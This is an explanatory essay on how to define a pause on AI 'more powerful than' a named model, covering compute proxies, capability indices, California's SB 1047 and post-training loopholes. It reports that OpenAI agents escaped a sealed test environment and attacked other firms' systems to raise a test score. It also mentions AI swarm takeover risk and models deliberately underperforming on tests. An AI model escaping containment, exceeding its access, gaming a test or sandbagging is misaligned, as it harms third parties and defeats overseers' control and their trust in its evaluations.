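# Pausing AI "more powerful than model X": loopholes in the definition and the alternatives

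## Where the idea of pausing at a named model comes from

A capability-relative pause is a halt on developing AI systems more capable than a named existing model. The best-known proposal for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. The letter, dated 22 March, called on every AI laboratory to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest language model on the market, eight days earlier. The letter has gathered about 31,800 signatures.

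The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. The signatories did not say how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) noted a week later.

The signatories described the pause as a step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", not a halt to all AI research. They asked laboratories to keep making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". These two requests are in tension, because most people would consider a GPT-4 that gets more answers right to be more powerful, and the letter contains no test for deciding which improvements make a system "more powerful than GPT-4".

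Naming a model still made the request easy to grasp, because everyone following the subject knew GPT-4 and nobody needed a unit of measurement. Within days, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis pointed out an obvious drawback in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*. The wording set the limit at one company's existing product and let every company behind it catch up, including firms whose staff had signed the letter. In response to a similar worry about rival countries, the institute said six months was too short for them to catch up.

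The Future of Life Institute gave that reply in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter. One of the questions includes the remark that "we don't even know what 'more powerful than GPT-4' means". The institute did not dispute this, but answered that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as "a good proxy for how powerful it is", so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. Elsewhere on the page, it summarized its demand as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4".

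So within nine days the proposal had three versions: more powerful, larger, and trained with more computation. A model can exceed GPT-4 on one of these measures but not another. Size usually means the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and training computation grows roughly with size multiplied by the amount of data. A model half the size of GPT-4 that learned from four times as much text would therefore have used about twice the computation. Few people worried about such cases in 2023, for a fairly good reason.

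### How developers make and run a model

Training a modern language model begins with pre-training, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns from a broad body of data. It mostly does this by predicting the next fragment of text, with a small correction to its parameters each time. Engineers measure the computation ("compute") in floating-point operations, or FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, which is why only a handful of companies could attempt such a run.

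Post-training covers all later training of the same model. It includes fine-tuning, which is training on additional, usually narrower data, such as worked examples of good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. For the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023, the extra training typically used less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training.

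After training, the developer runs the model for users. The parameters stay fixed, but each answer still requires computation, called inference compute. A developer can use more of it, for instance by having the model reason at length before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this practice has become widespread among developers.

Most people only use a model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. A scaffold may be as simple as a calculator the model can call or as complex as a program that assigns subtasks to dozens of copies of the model.

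The 2023 letter called for a pause on "training". Read literally, that covers pre-training and, arguably, post-training, but not inference or scaffolds.

### Why compute stood in for capability

The institute's choice of proxy rested on scaling laws, the regularities that researchers found when they trained many models of different sizes and compared the results. In their simplest form the error of a language model falls with training compute along a power curve:

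L(C) = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

Here L is the average error in predicting unseen text, C is training compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the compute then leaves 10^(−0.05), or about 89%, of the removable error. The gain is modest but dependable, and it accumulates with further increases in compute. Epoch AI, a research group whose figures appear in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimates that training took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, an increase of roughly four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). With b at 0.05, that increase would remove 37% of the removable error.

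People care about what a model can do, not its prediction error, but models with lower error also tended to do better on exams, programming problems and much else. A developer who knew how much compute a planned training run would use could therefore make a decent guess at the model's general capability. The institute's answer was a fair summary of the evidence in March 2023.

The guess holds only while training methods stay the same, and they keep improving. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finds that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling has halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, performance that first took 10^25 FLOP would take an eighth of that, 1.25 × 10^24, two years later. Improvements after pre-training add to these gains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training compute grows by a factor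 of four to five a year, that better pre-training methods raise effective growth to more than a factor of ten, and that post-training enhancements raise it to more than thirty. By these figures, counting only training compute would understate each year's effective growth by a factor of at least six.

The thirtyfold figure is the least certain of these because it depends on converting the benefit of a better prompt or a new tool into training compute. Davidson and colleagues devised a measure for this called the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from another technique.

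An invented model will make the arithmetic concrete. Call it Model X, and let its developer have trained it with 10^25 FLOP, about half of Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4. (That estimate is itself uncertain by a factor of about five from end to end, which would have been awkward for anyone trying to enforce the 2023 pause by counting operations.) The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Model X, on its own, scores 60 out of 100 on a mathematics test. Its training compute, C, is 10^25 FLOP.
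2. With a calculator attached, Model X scores 70.
3. A model of the same family without a calculator would need 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training to score 70. This is C′.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, which is 5.

Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5 on at least one test, and some had gains above 20. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from published results and ran no experiments themselves. Those results often gave only a lower bound. For example, if an enhanced model beat a plain one trained with 20 times the compute, the gain was more than 20. The researchers say they have little confidence in any single estimate and more in the general picture.

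A gain also applies only to the test used to measure it. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that the company fine-tuned on human examples and preferences, shows a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. Likewise, a calculator does not make Model X equivalent to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, because it helps only with arithmetic, while more pre-training tends to help with nearly everything. A narrow gain matters for a pause if it improves a dangerous capability.

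### Evasion and misapplication

If a legislature copied the 2023 wording and banned anyone from training an AI system more powerful than Model X, the law could go wrong in two quite different ways.

In the first, which can be called evasion, a developer follows the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. The developer trains nothing new and leaves Model X's parameters unchanged, but builds a scaffold around it. The combination can then break into computer networks as effectively as a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and used without a scaffold. Evasion in this sense requires no cunning or bad faith, since AI companies routinely build better scaffolds.

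The other failure is misapplication, where the rule stops models that there was no reason to stop. If the legislature reads "more powerful" as "trained with more compute", as the institute suggested, a weather-forecasting model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be illegal, even though it cannot write a sentence or a line of code.

Fixing one of these failures in the law tends to worsen the other. If the legislature changes "train" to "improve", the law covers the scaffold, but it also covers the engineer who corrects Model X's arithmetic, and perhaps the one who makes it more reliable at spotting dangerous requests. If the legislature exempts small improvements so that this work can continue, a developer can make a series of them that adds up to a large one. The 2023 letter already had this problem, because it called for systems to become more accurate without becoming more powerful.

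### From pausing to pacing

No leading laboratory announced a pause on the letter's terms in 2023, and the dispute over its wording had little practical importance until the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs, and perhaps of other firms, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

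A second open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared a week after the disclosure, this time from inside the industry. More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other developers, including senior executives, signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

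The petition was a request to prepare. It did not call for an immediate slowdown, name a model or set a threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, approved of this because people with very different views of the danger could all sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, complained in the same post that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security incidents or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz has the better argument for a petition, because its purpose was to gather signatures and vague wording attracted more of them. A law would have to be more precise, and lawmakers were already taking an interest. In a letter dated 4 September 2026 on the New York State Assembly website, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI described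 coordinated pacing as probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the July letter and went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them for alignment problems (failures to do what their makers intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei considered current models far more useful for this research, and argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development around that summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had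 shown a swarm of agents pursuing a goal with fanatical devotion. He warned that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

The case for slowing down now is stronger than the case against having slowed down in 2023. The earlier letter listed uses for the time, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and a system of audits, none of which required better models to study. Amodei is also an interested party. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all.

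Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in a follow-up at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But the comparison with existing models has continued even as the term changed from "pausing" to "pacing". In *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project defined pacing as controlling when developers build AIs "above a specified capability level". Somebody has to specify that level, and the easiest way is still to name a well-known model. The group suggested a composite index of test scores as one measure, and acknowledged that the pace of progress is an imperfect proxy for the risk.

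Anthropic's own commitments also use an existing model as the reference point. One of them is a short wait before the company uses a new model for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment as applying to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" and finds the wait absurdly short. The reference point here is whichever model currently leads, so it changes over time, unlike GPT-4. But someone at Anthropic must still decide whether a new model is ahead of the current leader, and the Future of Life Institute used a proxy to answer the same kind of question in 2023.

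## What "more powerful than" can mean

A regulator who had to enforce a ban on systems more powerful than Model X would first need a way to compare a new model with it. The phrase has at least six readings. A new model could count as more powerful if:

1. it is larger, meaning that it has more parameters;
2. its developer used more compute to train it;
3. it scores higher than Model X on every test;
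4. it scores higher on an index that weights many tests and combines them into one number;
5. it scores higher on tests of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a biological weapon;
6. it scores higher when testers bring out the best it can do, with whatever prompts, tools and running time work best.

Size and compute describe how a developer made a model. Company records can establish both, but size and compute are only indirect evidence of what the model can do. The other readings of "more powerful than" compare ability directly, but each model is better at some tasks than others, and there is no natural way to combine these strengths and weaknesses into a single total.

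### Two models with no fixed order

Suppose Model X scores 60 in coding, 50 in biology and 40 in mathematics, and Model Y scores 70, 40 and 45. Y leads by 51.7 to 50 on a simple average, but X leads by 50 to 48.75 if biology counts double. The order flips when the weight on biology passes 1.5, and no fact about either model makes 1.4 a better weight than 1.6. Two regulators could therefore read the scores correctly and reach opposite decisions. One worried about biological weapons would weight biology heavily and allow Y, while one worried about cyberattacks would weight coding heavily and ban it.

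Requiring a higher score on every test avoids the choice of weights, but a developer could evade that rule with almost no effort. Y's developer could raise its coding and mathematics scores to 95 and stay legal for as long as its biology score stayed at 50 or below. A rule that bans any model with a higher score on even one test goes wrong in the other direction. Imagine a clearly weaker model that has a 5% chance of beating X on any given test, through luck or some quirk of its training data. Over 40 independent tests it has an 87% chance of beating X somewhere. (Real tests overlap, which lowers the figure.)

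Real profiles are less uneven than these invented ones. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks, or standardized tests, rank AI models. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks put every model in the same order, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated. The median was 0.73, and it was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. So most benchmarks will rank two models in the same order if their abilities are far apart. Rankings differ more for models of similar ability, and a pause would produce many such models, because every developer would have a reason to build right up to the limit.

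### How the Epoch Capabilities Index makes one number

Those correlations are the main justification for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an attempt to put all language models on a single scale. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average would not work, because models have taken different tests and because a benchmark usually stops being informative within one to three years, once the best models score near 100%. The ECI uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which "stitched" benchmarks together through models that had taken more than one of them. If one model took tests A and B and another took tests B and C, their results on B link A and C.

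School examiners use the same technique to compare pupils who sat papers of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should therefore score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The steeper benchmark separates models better when their capabilities are close to its difficulty, but worse when they are far from it.

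Epoch AI's software estimates all the values of C, D and α together from the scores alone, with no assumptions about a model's age, maker or training compute. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them, with a 90% interval around each estimate.

A legislature could then write the limit as "no model above 140." This would be the most workable version of the weighted-index reading, but a single number leaves out much of what a pause is supposed to control.

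In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one dimension of general capability accounts for only about half the variation in scores. A second, much weaker pattern separates models that are good at working through long tasks on their own from models that are good at vision and mathematics. The post calls it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models sit at one end. The dominant dimension may reflect one deep ability that lifts every skill, or developers may work on each skill separately and improve them all because customers want them all. If the second explanation is right, a pause based on the index could miss a developer improving one dangerous skill and leaving the rest alone, because the model's overall score would hardly change. The Claudiness pattern is some evidence for that explanation, though the post treats that evidence as weak.

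Hacking is an obvious example of a skill that a general index can measure poorly. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and that Epoch had to add 34 more to build a separate cyber index. Getting better at hacking, the skill that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face in July 2026, would barely have moved a model closer to a ceiling on the general index.

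Epoch AI lists other limits. A highly specialized model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Developers can also train with the benchmarks in mind, which inflates their models' scores. And because the software fits all the data jointly, new results can shift a model's score even if nobody has changed or retested the model. This matters little for a research tool, but under a legal ceiling of 140, a model that scored just below the limit in March could be illegal in June.

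A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, makes a more basic criticism. It compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each step, and calls the tendency to do well on benchmarks a "funhouse mirror" of general capability. Step size matters a great deal for measuring the speed of progress. It matters less for a pause, which depends only on which of two models is higher, because stretching a scale does not change the order. The bigger problem for a pause is that benchmark performance may give a distorted picture of general capability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an extension of the method posted on LessWrong, splits the single score into four skills. This describes the models more faithfully, but someone must again decide how much each skill counts, which was the original difficulty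 in comparing X and Y.

### Comparisons that developers already make

AI companies routinely compare new models with old ones, for a narrower purpose. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how its members do this and calls it a relative capability assessment. The developer chooses benchmarks that track broad ability and leave the best models room to improve. It prompts both models the same way, checks that test questions have not leaked into the training data, and repeats the tests with different wording. It also checks whether a model with a low score was unable to answer or refused to.

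A developer can treat a new model as safe on biology if it scores consistently lower there than an older model the developer judged safe to release without safeguards. If the new model scores about the same as one that needed safeguards, the developer can release it with similar safeguards.

What a higher score means for a developer depends on how close the models are to a worrying level of ability. When both are far from it, the developer may accept a modest gain without further study. Close to that level, even a small gain is a reason for deeper testing, and members of the Frontier Model Forum may choose to test more models than they need to. The comparison is a quick filter, and a mistake on the cautious side adds a few weeks of work. A capability-relative pause would use the same comparison to make the final decision on whether a model is legal, and benchmarks are poorly suited to that.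 The Forum acknowledges that developers run and score them inconsistently, that few people check whether they measure what they are meant to, and that a model can gain an entirely new ability, such as operating a computer, while looking weaker on older tests.

### DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, nearly two years after GPT-4. If governments had adopted the 2023 letter's wording and kept it in force, they would have had to decide whether R1 was "more powerful than GPT-4".

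R1's training compute is fairly easy to estimate, because DeepSeek published so much about it. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* multiplies these figures:

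6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The first phase of reinforcement learning, which taught the model to reason at length, added about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the total at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

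R1 was still a much better model. In a 2025 snapshot of the index, Epoch AI scored R1 at 138.0 and the original GPT-4 at 125.7. On a mock version of the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1 got 53% and GPT-4 got 1%. Under the index's formula, GPT-4 should score about 22% and R1 about 78% on a benchmark whose difficulty is halfway between their index scores and whose results rise as steeply with capability as ARC-AGI's.

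| Reading of "more powerful" | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Would the pause have caught R1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active | OpenAI has not published the number | Nobody outside OpenAI could tell |
| More training compute | About 4 × 10^24 FLOP | About 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Better on every test | Handles text only | Also accepts images | No, if any test includes pictures |
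| Better on a weighted index | ECI 138.0 | ECI 125.7 | Yes |
| Better on dangerous tasks | Depends on the tasks | Depends on the tasks | The general index cannot settle it |
| Better at its best | Reasons at length before answering | Answers more or less directly | Almost certainly |

The proxy that the Future of Life Institute suggested in 2023 would have allowed R1 by a wide margin, and the uncertainty in GPT-4's figure is probably too small to change that. A pause set at Model X's 10^25 FLOP would also have allowed R1, which used less than half that much compute. The index would clearly have put R1 over the limit. Whether the pause covered R1 would therefore have depended entirely on the choice of reading, which the letter left open.

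Comparing models by size would be hard even if OpenAI published its figures. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and someone would have to decide which number the law counts. Comparing models by their ability on dangerous tasks is even harder to do from general scores. A danger threshold avoids part of the problem by setting a fixed level of ability on the dangerous task instead of using a reference model.

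### California's performance clause

California's legislators tried to write this kind of comparison into law. Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have imposed safety duties, not a pause, on the developers of models powerful enough to count as "covered models". The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by commonly used benchmarks.

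*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the second clause as an attempt to "future-proof" the bill against better algorithms. The clause fixed the comparison to 2024, so the reference point would not move. It also relied on what a developer could reasonably expect, so the rule could apply before training.

The reference model did not exist. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, noted that no known model had crossed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024. So nobody could run benchmarks on it, and the bill did not name the benchmarks. Before training its own model, a cautious developer would have had to estimate how a hypothetical model would have performed and then predict whether its own would do as well.

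The clause would also have covered more models every year, as its drafters intended. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, the rate in the *International AI Safety Report*, then matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would take 1.25 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and about 1.6 × 10^24 in 2028.

According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics of this clause worried that the law would eventually ensnare smaller models that had similar general capability but did worse on any given benchmark. In June 2024 Wiener removed the clause and added a condition that the training compute must cost more than $100 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called the change "the big flip" because an "or" had become an "and". The old wording could cover a cheap but very capable model, whereas the new wording would exclude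 even a model trained with 10^26 operations once that much compute cost $100 million or less. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then cited the cost floor as proof that the bill was not onerous, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

The clause was therefore dropped because of whom it might cover, before anyone knew whether it could work. The objection has some force if a given level of capability becomes less dangerous over time, for instance because defenders have had longer to prepare. If it stays just as dangerous, a small 2028 model that matches a giant 2024 model needs the same precautions, and a law that covers it is working as intended.

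Somebody would also have had to announce each year how much compute was then needed to match 2024's performance. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in *Loper Bright*, that federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that, under a federal law modelled on the May draft, companies could challenge an agency's updated numbers in court unless Congress had explicitly authorized the agency to set them.

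### Capability appears only after training

A ban on training has to apply before the model exists, but a developer can measure a model's power only once it exists. MIRI would ideally limit capabilities directly, but it rejects the idea because by the time developers have trained a model and learned what it can do, a sufficiently dangerous one may be impossible to contain.

Even when scaling laws accurately forecast a model's average error, a regulator still has to infer from that error whether the model can write a working cyberattack, and this inference is much less reliable than the forecast.

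A regulator could take the more modest approach of requiring tests at intervals during training and ordering the developer to stop once the model matches Model X. Developers do track how well a model predicts scientific and technical text during training. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that benchmarks may be of little use for assessing a model before fine-tuning, and that methods for testing a partly trained model and predicting its later performance are not yet reliable. The regulator could easily approve a model at the last checkpoint and then find that it exceeded the limit after post-training.

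Regulators could still test the finished model and forbid its release. This is a reasonable rule against misuse by customers. It does much less about a model that causes harm while still inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### Which Model X, and tested how?

OpenAI sold several different models under the name GPT-4. The March 2023 version scores 125.7 on Epoch AI's index, the June 2023 version 122.2, and GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, 127.6. Meta's Llama 3.1-70B scores 125.6. A pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would ban Llama 3.1-70B if it referred to the June version but allow it if it referred to the March version, though by a margin far too small to be meaningful.

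A careful drafter would name a dated version of the model and require its developer to keep a working copy, so that testers could run new benchmarks on it years later. This would fix the reference point, but developers would keep releasing more powerful models while lawmakers debated. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (July 2026). If a legislature named the best model when it began drafting, the finished law would probably ban several products already on sale.

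Even with the version settled, its score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get the best performance from a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, rises from 136.2 to 139.2 on the index when testers let it reason for longer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that better prompts and tools can also bring out abilities months after release that nobody could elicit at launch.

Suppose Model X scored 60 in coding at its release. Two years later, testers with better tools get 68 from the unchanged model, and a new model, Z, scores 65 with the same tools. If the law fixed the ceiling at 60, it would ban Z, although Z is worse at coding than a model that everyone may already use. If the law requires testers to measure Model X again, Z is legal, but the ceiling rises whenever somebody builds a better tool. Measuring again is the fairer comparison, and the Forum's advice to prompt both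 models in the same way supports this approach. But it also allows new models to become more capable in practice than Model X was when the law took effect.

Testers can trust a high score more than a low one, because a model may refuse to answer or may deliberately underperform.

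## Training an existing model further

Further training changes what Model X can do, whereas better prompts and tools bring out what it can already do. A regulator therefore has to decide whether a further-trained Model X is still Model X. If it is, its developer can keep training it for years without it ever counting as a new model. If any change to the parameters makes a new model, then even training Model X to stop one unwanted behavior makes one, and somebody must check whether it is more powerful than the old one.

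The European Union treats further training differently depending on who does it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, a model begins with its large pre-training run, and any later changes by its developer count as part of the same model. Another company that trains it further becomes responsible for the result only if the change is large. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers copy, merge and retrain models so freely that it is hard to say where one ends and the next begins. The definition suits the AI Act, under which developers of the most advanced models are expected to keep assessing them for as long as they exist. But in a pause that banned only new models, it would let Model X's developer improve Model X without limit while every competitor stayed below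 it.

### Fine-tuning, reasoning training and expansion

Fine-tuning is the route that takes the least compute. It usually takes under 1% of the compute used in pre-training, so fine-tuning Model X would rarely take more than 10^23 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos put the figure at under 0.01% in some cases. Fine-tuning mostly sharpens abilities that a model already has, but there are exceptions. For example, a method called UL2R greatly improved a language model's test results with between 0.1% and 1% of the model's pre-training compute.

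Reinforcement learning for reasoning takes more compute and usually adds more capability. The model writes many long attempts at a problem, and a program checks the answers. This works best where a computer can do the checking, as in mathematics and programming. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an announcement from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes one kind of exercise. An AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model in training has to rebuild it, and the program's own tests show whether it succeeded. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental model related to R1, went from 10% to 71% on a 2024 mathematics competition after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as the model's pre-training.

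In model expansion, a developer copies the parameters of a small trained model into part of a larger network, adds new parameters around them and continues training. The larger network learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected estimates of the compute this saves, which range from 20% to 76%. The highest figure comes from an image-recognition model, and the same experiment found savings of 39% and 60% for two small language models.

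With a 50% saving, a developer could use the same compute as Model X, 10^25 FLOP, to produce a model that would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch. With a 20% saving, the from-scratch equivalent is 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and with a 76% saving it is about 4.2 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the legal threshold for expanded models to offset the saving. That is reasonable in principle, but a regulator would have to pick one number from a wide range, based on evidence from models much smaller than those a pause would target.

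### What reasoning training adds

OpenAI introduced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in 2024, and probably built it on its existing model GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. The score on the hardest level of a school mathematics test rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI, writing with contributors from Google DeepMind, estimates that the added training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Using the same compute for more pre-training would barely have changed the scores.

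Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses these improvements as compute-equivalent gains, meaning how many times more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the reasoning model. It estimates this by fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores of one family of models. For o1 on the science questions, the gain is about 9. The gains for other OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10, and probably took less than 20% more training compute.

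Part of this gain comes from letting the model think for longer when it answers. Testers could roughly separate the two effects in the Claude models by switching the long thinking off, and they found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Because the two factors multiply, each accounts for about a threefold improvement in a tenfold gain.

These estimates are weak because Epoch AI had few models to work with, had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and ignored other improvements in training methods over the same period. The gain also varies by subject. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models were hardly better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. But even a threefold gain would let a developer get around a limit on total compute. Suppose a rival of Model X's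 developer has a base model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 9 × 10^23 of reasoning training. Even with every operation counted, the total is 9.9 × 10^24, just under Model X. On science and mathematics tests, the result would match an ordinary model of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 9 × 10^25 if it is allowed to reason at length.

According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o, and for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from post-training alone. Epoch AI is less sure about o3, which may have started from a later model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A pause on models trained with more compute than GPT-4.5 would therefore have allowed GPT-5. If SemiAnalysis is right that GPT-5 started from GPT-4o,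 a pause in 2024 that banned only new pre-training runs would have allowed it too.

AI in general advanced quickly during those 18 months. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. The speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, though the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused it.

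### Post-training's growing share of compute

When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, so it mattered little how a law treated the rest. Epoch AI gives two reasons why that has changed. First, an operation used for reasoning training now adds more capability than one used for pre-training, so simply adding up operations understates the effect of reasoning training. Second, developers use large amounts of compute on work that the total often leaves out, such as training reward models, which are separate models that grade the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A laboratory may generate millions of answers to train a reward model, and the reward model's quality largely determines what the main model learns.

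Post-training's share of compute has also grown quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. That growth has to slow once post-training makes up most of the total, as it already does for at least one model. Cursor's *Composer* page puts the share at 85% for Composer 2.5, a coding model released in May 2026. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had published for anyone to download, and used five to six times as much compute to train it further as had gone into the base model.

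The figure includes continued pre-training on code as well as reinforcement learning, and a coding specialist that gets its base model for free is not typical of the leading laboratories. But Composer 2.5 has the same base as the previous version, Composer 2, so the whole difference between them came from further training. On a test of software repairs in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Composer 2.5 scored 79.8%, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was clearly ahead of Composer 2.5 on a test of command-line work.

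Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that regulators may have many more companies to watch if developers can reach the frontier without enormous pre-training runs. Compute thresholds work partly because only a few companies can afford such runs, and regulators know who they are. Regulators could miss, for example, a maker of coding software that starts from a downloaded base model.

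### The 15% rule

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for a line between ordinary fine-tuning and what they call disguised retraining. They would ignore fine-tuning up to 15% of the compute used to train the original model, and count it toward the legal threshold beyond that. The 15% comes from a scaling law. Error in predicting text varies by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute, so a fall of about 2% is needed to be confident that a model has really improved. If error falls with compute to the power of 0.15, the compute required is:

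0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more than the original, which they round up to 15%.

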